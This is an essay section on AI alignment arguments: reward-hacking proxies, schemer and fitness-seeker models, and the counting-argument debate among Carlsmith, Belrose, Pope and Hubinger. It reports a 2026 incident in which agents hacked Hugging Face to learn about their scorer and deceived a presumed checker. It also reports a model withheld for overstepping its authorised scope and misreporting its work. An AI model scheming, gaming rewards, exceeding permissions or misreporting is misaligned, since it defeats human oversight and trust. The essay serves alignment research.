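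The general lesson of the analogy with evolution is that a trained system need not aim at what its training rewarded. A participant in the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argued that other examples would support this equally well. The coin game is a cleaner example. Another participant added that evolution might become the better comparison for AIs that do much of their learning after training. Such an AI would resemble an animal that starts with a few inherited drives and acquires most of its aims later. Neither evolution nor the coin game shows how often a language model will settle on a proxy, or how bad the proxy will be.

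### Which motives get reinforced

Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and reward hacking (earning a reward in ways the developers didn't intend) are real problems in today's systems, but they deny that this makes catastrophe likely. How dangerous a reward hack is depends partly on the motive behind it. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to think about such motives.

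Their behavioral selection model starts from parts of a network that drive its behaviour, which they call cognitive patterns. A pattern ends up with influence over the finished AI if the actions it causes during training get it reinforced. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that could all do this as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
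- Schemers want that influence because it will help them achieve some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges have a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn rewards, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge would all cheat in training whenever cheating got them more reward. An AI that wanted what its developers intended would refuse, so it would get less reward than the other three in those cases. After training, the schemer would look for ways to take power from people. The fitness-seeker might too, if that were the best way to secure its reward. The kludge would probably keep using its old tricks and wouldn't competently pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

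A simplified calculation shows how much such cases matter. Treat training as evidence about the AI's motive, as in the example of the three characters who might have written flawed code. Suppose an AI with the intended goal misses the reward on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks, because the tests or raters reward the wrong thing, while an AI with some proxy goal misses it on a fraction $\delta$. If each task is independent, then after $n$ rewarded tasks

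$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})}=\text{starting odds}\times\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)^n$$

Suppose the intended goal starts out 100 times as likely as the proxy.

| Intended goal misses the reward | Proxy misses the reward | Odds on the intended goal after 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 100 to 1 |
| On 1% of tasks | Never | 1 to 230 |
| On 1% of tasks | On 2% of tasks | 2.6 million to 1 |

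In the first row, both goals fit the training rewards equally well, so the starting odds determine which one training settles on. The second row shows that a strong initial advantage can disappear if a few rewards are wrong. In the third, the proxy loses because it fails more often than the intended goal, as "move right" did once the coin sometimes appeared elsewhere.

However, varied tasks can't eliminate the goal of getting a high score in the same way. An AI that wants a high score, and can tell what will earn it, will do honest work whenever that scores highest. It never does worse in training than an AI with the intended goal, so $\delta$ stays near zero, and every mistake in the rewards favours it. A checker that catches more cheating lowers $\varepsilon$ and removes clumsier cheats, but it doesn't make score-seeking do worse than the intended goal.

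The starting odds of each goal therefore matter. Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve some distant purpose, while a reward-seeker just tries to do well. But a network that has learned from human writing starts with a strong tendency to play a helpful character, and few characters in books care about a training signal.

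The one test of how long such a tendency lasts isn't encouraging. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 2% of the fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model mostly ignore the charter it had read about. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels helped the game agents. A small number of cases in which two motives lead to different actions can therefore have a large effect in either direction.

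The formula simplifies real training. Gradient descent adjusts one network, which can have several motives at once, rather than choosing between complete motives. Mallen also warns that his model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. He expects cultural processes to matter too, as they do for people, once AIs have better memory and can communicate with one another over long periods. If he is right, an AI that leaves training with an acceptable goal might not keep it.

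### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account so far of what AI agents seemed to want during a serious incident. The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

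The instructions allowed the agents to solve each task in only one way. For perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test, that way didn't work, so an agent couldn't pass by following the instructions. Many of the agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the scorer. They believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents put enormous effort into using deception to pass a check that didn't exist.

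The investigators had an AI model label the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
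| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classed about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

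This is good evidence that capable agents can pursue a score by means they know their instructions don't allow. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

The agents' behavior is weaker evidence for pure score-seeking. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to get information for the others, and agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own score. Some reasoned that their own chances were already gone, so they had little to lose, but others were just trying to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. A mixture of drives, including one to pass the test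 and one to cooperate, seems to fit better than a single goal. In Mallen's terms, that would be closer to a kludge than to a fitness-seeker.

The incident is weak evidence about the agents' long-term goals. Their stated aims mostly concerned the test they were taking, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. An agent behaving well to gain power later would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack. But a search of written reasoning could miss a motive that an agent didn't write down. The investigators also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

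The incident also does not show how common such motives are. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied the roughly 1,200 that found a way to communicate with one another. Many had impossible tasks, and seeing others cheat apparently encouraged them to join in.

### A model that finished more of its work

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained why in a statement published in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The model had improved on "model laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. But it didn't meet the company's bar for staying within what users had authorised or for accurately reporting its work to them.

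According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so might be unsafe. Jain said it is still hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. These aims conflict whenever the obstacle is a limit that someone set on purpose. An AI that wants to finish by any means will treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. A false report of its work might come from wanting approval.

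But those are guesses about motives. A model could also overstep because it misjudged what the user wanted, or misreport its work because it lost track of what it had done. OpenAI hasn't attributed a long-term goal to the model, and its plans suggest it considers the problem fixable. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes plans to keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the new rewards depend on what the model reports, they could instead teach it to report more convincingly.

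Newer models sometimes do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how it graded the model in reinforcement learning. The company was measuring its own product, but the results suggest that developers can move $a$ in both directions within a few weeks.

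The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could explain as much as they did because the agents wrote down what they were doing. If later models write less of this down, proxies could become harder to identify even as they become rarer.

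### Proxies people could live with

Some proxies are acceptable. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which evolution gave people because it made them eat. Hunger is harmless in a society where food is cheap, even though nobody would call it an "aligned" motive. An unintended preference becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the people in charge. The Hugging Face test came close to creating this situation, because agents given impossible tasks had no honest way to pass.

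So $a$ depends on the AI's role and circumstances as well as on its goal. Suppose that, among goals near human concepts, training produces the intended one 40% of the time, a desire for approval 40% of the time, and a drive to finish tasks by any means 20% of the time. For a closely supervised chat assistant, the chance that each is acceptable might be 100%, 90% and 50%, which gives

$$a = 0.4\times1+0.4\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=0.86$$

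For an agent that works alone for days with broad access to computers, the chances might be 100%, 40% and 5%, which lowers $a$ to 0.57. The numbers are invented, but the drop comes entirely from what the agent can do.

### More reinforcement learning, less human text

Developers have been adding more reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks a computer can check. This could plausibly lower both $a$ and $w$, the probability that training lands near human concepts.

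The effect on $a$ comes from mistakes in the rewards. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the effect in the simple model depends on $\varepsilon n$, the expected number of tasks on which the intended goal loses out. Doubling the number of tasks does no extra damage if developers also halve the error rate. If they don't, the odds shift further toward score-seeking with every task. More reinforcement learning is therefore not bad in itself, and OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that better grading can outweigh the effect of more training. Still, as agents take on longer and harder tasks, their work will be harder for people and programs to check, which pushes $\varepsilon$ up.

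$w$ would fall if the extra training produced aims that don't come from human writing. Marks and colleagues thought their account might weaken as post-training grows. The game agents, which had no human text to draw on, are an extreme example of where this could lead.

The evidence from 2026 mostly points to a lower $a$ rather than a lower $w$. Getting a passing score, finishing the job and helping one's peers are all things people want, and one agent continued the attack partly because its peers were doing it. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from chatbots' stated preferences. Agents reason in human language, and an AI model sorted their motives into categories with human names, so an aim without a human name would be easy to miss.

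Some goals are also hard to classify as human or non-human. A drive to make whatever check is running return a pass could count as the human wish to do well in an exam, or as something only a trained network would have. Classifying it one way or the other only moves the boundary around human concepts, so the chance of an acceptable goal stays about the same.

Suppose heavier reinforcement learning lowers $w$ from 0.9 to 0.8 and $a$ from 0.4 to 0.2. The chance of an acceptable goal then falls from 36% to 16%. The change in $w$ alone would lower it only to 32%, and the change in $a$ alone to 18%. For an agent like this, a better estimate of how often the rewards are wrong would be more useful than further evidence that it thinks in human concepts.

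## Counting arguments for scheming and for small targets compared

Better rewards can make many proxy goals less likely, but they do much less against a schemer, which tries to earn whatever developers reward. The best-known reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. People often attack or defend it together with the small-target argument, but the two count different things, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other.

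### Many goals, one strategy

*Scheming AIs* defines "schemer" narrowly. An AI games its training if it understands its training process and aims to score well in it. It is a schemer only if it does so to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Carlsmith compares four kinds of AI that would all earn high reward. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the stretch of activity that the reward covers.

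- A training saint wants gold coins in the episode, as its developers intended.
- An AI with a misgeneralized goal wants something that nearly always goes along with getting the coins.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and collects coins because that will help it get there.

What he calls the strict counting argument starts from this list:

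1. Saints, reward-seekers and AIs with misgeneralized goals need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So more of the possible high-reward AIs are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith sets out this argument but doesn't rely on it. Step four follows if training is equally likely to produce each individual AI that earns high reward, and he sees no good reason to believe that. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where he ate. If he was equally likely to choose each restaurant, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, but if he was equally likely to choose each cuisine, the chance is 50%. If Bob has a favourite cuisine and we don't know which, the number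 of restaurants is much weaker evidence of where he ate than the 91% figure implies.

Training can also easily overcome a large count. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example with $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to find a non-schemer, and as he understands it, a very large training run may take more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if training favours non-schemers, for example because they earn more reward.

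The version that moves Carlsmith is the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong account of why training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters a little, since Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that an AI games its training so that the lab's staff get raises, which is a single odd goal. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled, and suspects it moves him partly because he has spent time around people who take scheming seriously.

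He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming overall for a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and human feedback on long real-world tasks. The estimate doesn't apply to any given chatbot.

Carlsmith thinks the small-target argument, on its own, ignores developers' power to select, which is also how carmakers hit tiny targets. The argument needs a reason to think that selection will fall short. According to the counting argument for scheming, it will fall short because schemers dominate even among the AIs that earn high reward, to which training will narrow the field.

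### What the critics object to

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument for scheming by using the same steps to predict that networks will merely memorise their training data. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas one that memorises can give almost any output there. By this reasoning, there are more networks that memorise, so training should produce one. Networks like the one that learned four-digit addition show that it usually doesn't. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version of the argument fails too, since there are also "lots of ways" to memorise.

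They blame the principle of indifference. They cite Bertrand's chords and point out that a falling die can have any orientation, so someone who spread probability evenly over orientations would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. Someone who considered only whether an event happens or not would give every event a 50% chance.

The AI researcher Alex Turner reached a similar but more specific verdict in a 2024 memo. He had written two papers about power-seeking that rest on counting, and he describes himself as an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He argues that the mistake is to count functions instead of measuring how much of the space of network weights leads to scheming.

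Turner concludes only that counting gives practically no reason to expect scheming from pretraining followed by human feedback. He doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and he sets aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. As developers do more of that kind of training, his conclusion covers fewer of the systems that matter.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Defeating an argument for scheming can't justify a number that low, because it only takes us back to whatever we believed before hearing it. They also sketch some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might be bad at the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has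 to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving.

This is the right sort of evidence, since it concerns what training favours. But the point about shallow networks is weaker for recent agents, which reason step by step in writing and so don't need to fit a long chain of reasoning into a single pass through their layers.

### Functions, programs or weights

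Belrose and Pope had in mind arguments by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, among others. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared AIs to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. Christ wants what God wants, and there is essentially one way to do that. Luther wants to follow the Bible, and a goal can refer to the Bible in several ways. Pascal obeys God because he has worked out that it is in his interest, and he could have almost any interests.

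Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions, and agreed that doing so is unsound. He counts programs or weight settings. To show why this matters, he offered an exercise in which a learner is given points that lie on a line and can either draw the line or memorise the points. A huge number of different programs draw the same line, so drawing it should not be counted as only one way to fit the points, against many ways to memorise them.

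For example, suppose a program is a string of 100 binary digits, and the computer ignores any digits left over when the program ends. If drawing the line takes 20 digits, the other 80 can be anything, so $2^{80}$ strings draw the line. If each way of memorising takes 60 digits, then $2^{40}$ strings implement each one. Even if there are $2^{30}$ ways to memorise, about a billion, only $2^{70}$ strings implement any of them. A random string is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to draw the line as to memorise, so counting strings this way predicts that learners generalize, and the parody no longer works.

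This makes counting defensible, but it doesn't settle whether schemers outnumber helpful AIs. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are the same argument, because a program that leaves its goal blank, so that any digits will do, is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". Suppose that specifying helpfulness takes 50 binary digits, in line with Carlsmith's estimate of the length needed to point to a concept. Then schemers outnumber helpful AIs by $2^{50}$ to one. But if a schemer needs 60 extra digits to work out that it should play along, helpful AIs outnumber schemers by $2^{10}$ to one. The commenter argues that any AI capable enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so the schemer needs almost no extra digits for that reasoning. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning takes more digits than the simpler goal saves. A difference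 of a few digits decides which kind of AI is more numerous, and nobody has measured it.

Belrose made three points in reply:

- Nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely long strings of programs in the way indifference requires. Weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption about which are likely. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from giving each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, and Belrose allowed that this part of the dispute might be about words.
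- Gradient descent doesn't pick programs this way, so a result about programs may not apply to neural networks.
- A count over weights should use the distribution from which developers actually draw the starting weights. That would owe nothing to indifference, but then the claim that more weight settings give schemers than saints is an empirical one, and it could easily be false.

Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to carry out the count, and said he hadn't had time to write up a formal version. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both reject counting over functions and think a count over weights would be meaningful, but neither can perform it. Researchers have estimated the volume of weight space that produces a given behaviour in small networks, but never the volume that produces a given goal in a large one.

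Hubinger put more weight on experiments. His team had trained models to reason deceptively and behave badly when they saw a certain trigger, and later safety training removed this behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately. The experiment is decent evidence that a schemer could survive further training, but it is barely relevant to whether training would create one.

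### A goal in a slot or a pattern of behaviour

Counting goals is most natural if an AI has one part that can pursue anything and a separate slot that holds whatever it is pursuing. One could then replace paperclips with staples and leave the rest of the AI unchanged. A goal realist can think of scheming this way. Goal reductionists like Belrose and Pope treat goals as patterns of behaviour, so on their view there is no slot whose possible contents we could count.

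Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot anyway, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and give up shortcuts that would work only for that goal.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly all the little black dots in its pond are flies, so natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that eat, and training likewise only has to produce systems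 that behave well in every scenario they are likely to encounter.

The difficulty is in the phrase "likely to encounter". If somebody flicks black pellets past the frog, the difference between flies and dots determines whether it gets fed. One commenter gave the human example of South Korea, where fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. People in new surroundings behave in ways that natural selection would hardly have favoured.

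Reductionism therefore doesn't make scheming impossible. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible scenario. In their terms, a schemer is an AI that behaves well wherever people could correct it and badly where they couldn't. Their view does make schemers harder to count, because it requires counting patterns of behaviour, and the overfitting parody shows that such counts are a poor guide to what training produces.

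Carlsmith answered that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will take him. If AIs plan like this, they are goal-directed enough to scheme, even if they have no separate internal slot for goals. People have no such slot either, and they scheme. But he accepts that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a thin sense.

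Agents that write out plans and follow them seem to meet Carlsmith's standard at least some of the time. But the Hugging Face attackers had a mixture of motives and don't look like systems with a single goal plugged in. Belrose later described the section on goal realism as a fallback, because on his view the counting argument fails if the principle of indifference is invalid, whatever one thinks about goals.

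### What Carlsmith conceded

Carlsmith granted that the hazy argument isn't rigorous, and that before seeing any evidence it would also have led him to take overfitting seriously. He doesn't regard the second point as a defect, because someone who knows nothing about networks should think they might well overfit, and it can be reasonable to give weight to a possibility that turns out false.

He returned to the example of Bob. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing. A guess based on counting would have been wrong, but this tells us little about where Bob eats. Seeing him seek out Mexican food in another city where Mexican restaurants were rare would tell us more. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit counts against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. A bias toward simple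 functions might favour schemers, and a rule like "behaves the same on new data" might not exclude them, since a schemer pursues its own goal everywhere.

The analogy favours Carlsmith's side a little too much, because overfitting and scheming both concern what a trained network does on inputs it hasn't seen, which makes them more alike than golf and lunch. But Carlsmith concedes the main point. He says that if there is good evidence that gradient descent disfavours schemers, it should quickly outweigh any count, and he would be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

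Another commenter questioned the use of overfitting at all, because early attempts to train networks often went wrong and researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid the problem. Their success doesn't show that expecting trouble was foolish, and we can't use it to predict how an unsolved problem will turn out. Belrose and Pope's own evidence partly supports this, since the good results for wide networks depend on carefully tuned training settings.

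Still, a solved problem is some evidence about a similar unsolved one, and much of this bias's strength seems to come from the architecture, which nobody designed to prevent or allow scheming. The more worrying difference is that researchers solved overfitting by testing networks on held-out data and trying something else when they failed, whereas a schemer would pass that test.

### The two arguments premise by premise

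| | Small-target argument | Counting argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| What people count | All possible goals, divided into acceptable and unacceptable | AIs that earn high reward, divided by whether they do so to gain power |
| Does every candidate already fit the training data? | No | Yes |
| Measure | Usually unstated: a number or volume of goals | Strict version: every high-reward AI counts equally. Hubinger: programs or weights. Hazy version: only a sense that there are many |
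| Other assumptions | A threshold for "acceptable", which depends on the AI's role | The AI plans, understands its training, cares about what happens after the episode, and would gain by scheming |
| Evidence that could shift it | How trained models behave on varied tasks, and where their concepts come from | What scheming costs in training, what gradient descent favours, and what goes on inside the AI. Good behaviour alone shifts it little |

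The most important difference is whether the candidate goals already fit the training data. The scheming argument counts only goals that do, while the small-target argument starts from all goals, so training data can rule out most of them. One participant in the debate pointed out that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels did much to correct the agents' goal, although astronomically many strange goals fit the new levels too. If the number of remaining goals determined the outcome, the agents should have learned one of the strange ones. This is evidence against predicting what an AI will learn from how many goals fit its training data. But it barely weakens the argument about schemers, because game agents can't scheme, and an AI that can scheme will go for the coin wherever developers put it, whatever its goal.

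The counting argument for scheming avoids that evidence but needs stronger assumptions. Even Hubinger thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text. The AI also has to care about what happens after the current episode, because otherwise it has no use for power later. Finally, scheming has to serve the AI's goal, which requires that goal to survive further training and the AI to have a good enough chance of eventually gaining power. *Scheming AIs* raises doubts about both.

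Reward can also favor saints over schemers if scheming hurts performance. The odds formula for proxy goals gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose schemers start with Carlsmith's invented advantage of $2^{100}$ to one, but their extra reasoning makes them miss the reward on one more task in 10,000 than saints do. The advantage is then gone after about 693,000 tasks, or about 69,000 if they miss one more task in 1,000.

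Mistakes in the rewards have the opposite effect, as they do with score-seekers. If the saint loses reward to faulty tests more often than the schemer loses it through its own slips, every task makes schemers more likely. To make scheming a greater disadvantage, Carlsmith suggests that developers put models under time pressure, make them reason in notes that people can read, and make real chances to escape hard to distinguish from traps. Developers can also train hard against bad goals before an AI understands its situation, since until then it can't hide them.

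### Which objections reach the small target

The objections about indifference and the choice of measure apply fully to the small-target argument. Belrose has asked people to stop calling mind-space "enormously broad" until they can give a non-arbitrary way to measure it. If anything, these objections weaken the small-target argument more, because it covers every conceivable goal, while the scheming argument covers only AIs that training could produce.

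*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's chords to press this objection but stops short of Belrose and Pope's position. In the discussion, an opponent compared a count to a growing mole, which should be tested but until then is more worrying than one that isn't growing. The author agreed that counting arguments give some evidence, but added that they should move us less the further they are from how developers actually train AIs. That seems right. The size of the target is a reasonable source of worry if we know only that an AI is intelligent, but for a model pretrained on human text, we already have test results that are more informative than a count.

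The overfitting parallel holds only where training data cover the cases that matter. Gyges describes a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly produce human-like intelligence by learning from data, because a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. Gyges answers that the same reasoning would seem to rule out autocorrect. Most of those situations are nonsense, and we have plenty of data about the rest, which resemble one another. Chat assistants that learned to follow instructions in English can even follow them in other languages.

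Another critic objected to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is biased toward generalizing "the way humans want". The critic argued that models generalize this way because developers notice when a model generalizes badly, guess what variety the data lacked, and collect more data. A small target may therefore be easy to hit if it consists of ordinary behaviour that developers can check. But developers can't make the same corrections to what an AI would do if it really could take over, because nobody has training data from that situation.

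Both arguments are weaker if an AI has no separate component that holds its goal. The small-target argument then has no list of goals from which training could draw, and it becomes a claim about how the AI behaves in dangerous situations. The chance of an acceptable result depends on how the AI's habits carry over to those situations. Such an AI may also be less inclined to push any one value to its limit. But this objection will apply less if developers succeed in building agents that pursue long-term objectives.

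None of this undermines the near-miss claim, because that claim doesn't depend on counting goals. Given enough power, Cross and colleagues' railway agent would cause its crash even if every other possible goal were harmless.

Gyges partly disagrees. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that spared people would change them, as people changed wolves into dogs, because humans as they are "would not be its favorite things". Gyges treats this as another counting argument, this time over all the things an AI might make. The criticism is fair if the claim is that AIs with slightly wrong goals would usually do this, since "usually" requires a distribution over wrong goals. It does not apply to the claim that a ruinous goal can pass strict tests, which requires no such distribution.

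### Schemers with human aims

Evidence that human data pulls goals toward human concepts raises $w$, and with it the chance of an acceptable goal. It need not lower the chance of scheming by as much, because people scheme too. *Scheming AIs* opens with a politician who pretends to care "deeply" about a voter's pet issue, a job candidate who feigns excitement about widgets, and a child who insincerely promises never to misbehave again.

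*A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, a 2024 debate between two imagined speakers, begins from the same observation. The advocate says that because people often hide their motives when they are being selected, we should take seriously the possibility that AIs will too. The sceptic replies that the comparison means little unless the behaviour has a similar cause in both. This reply is weaker for models trained on human text, because a model that has learned to imitate ambitious people has learned how they conceal their ambition.

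Evidence that models take their aims from human characters does count against one version of the argument. If training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal and schemers could have any goal, we would expect schemers to have goals unrelated to their training, such as Carlsmith's example of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and the evidence makes it less plausible still. But an AI with human-like aims could scheme for money, status, the survival of AIs like itself, or the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

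A human-like reluctance to deceive, in the form Carlsmith calls inhibition, would make a human-like AI less likely to scheme. How much a higher $w$ helps depends on how common that reluctance is. Suppose an AI whose goal lies outside human concepts has a 40% chance of being a schemer.

| Chance of scheming if the goal is near human concepts | Overall chance when $w=0.5$ | Overall chance when $w=0.9$ |
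|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 35% | 31% |

Learning that AIs usually have human-like goals cuts the danger by more than half in the top row but hardly changes it in the bottom row. Most of the evidence for a high $w$ shows that models use human concepts and play human characters, which is compatible with either row. Baines and colleagues' clerk is closer to the evidence we need, and it isn't reassuring. As far as anyone can tell, the model wasn't scheming, but the principles it praised in its charter did very little to restrain it.
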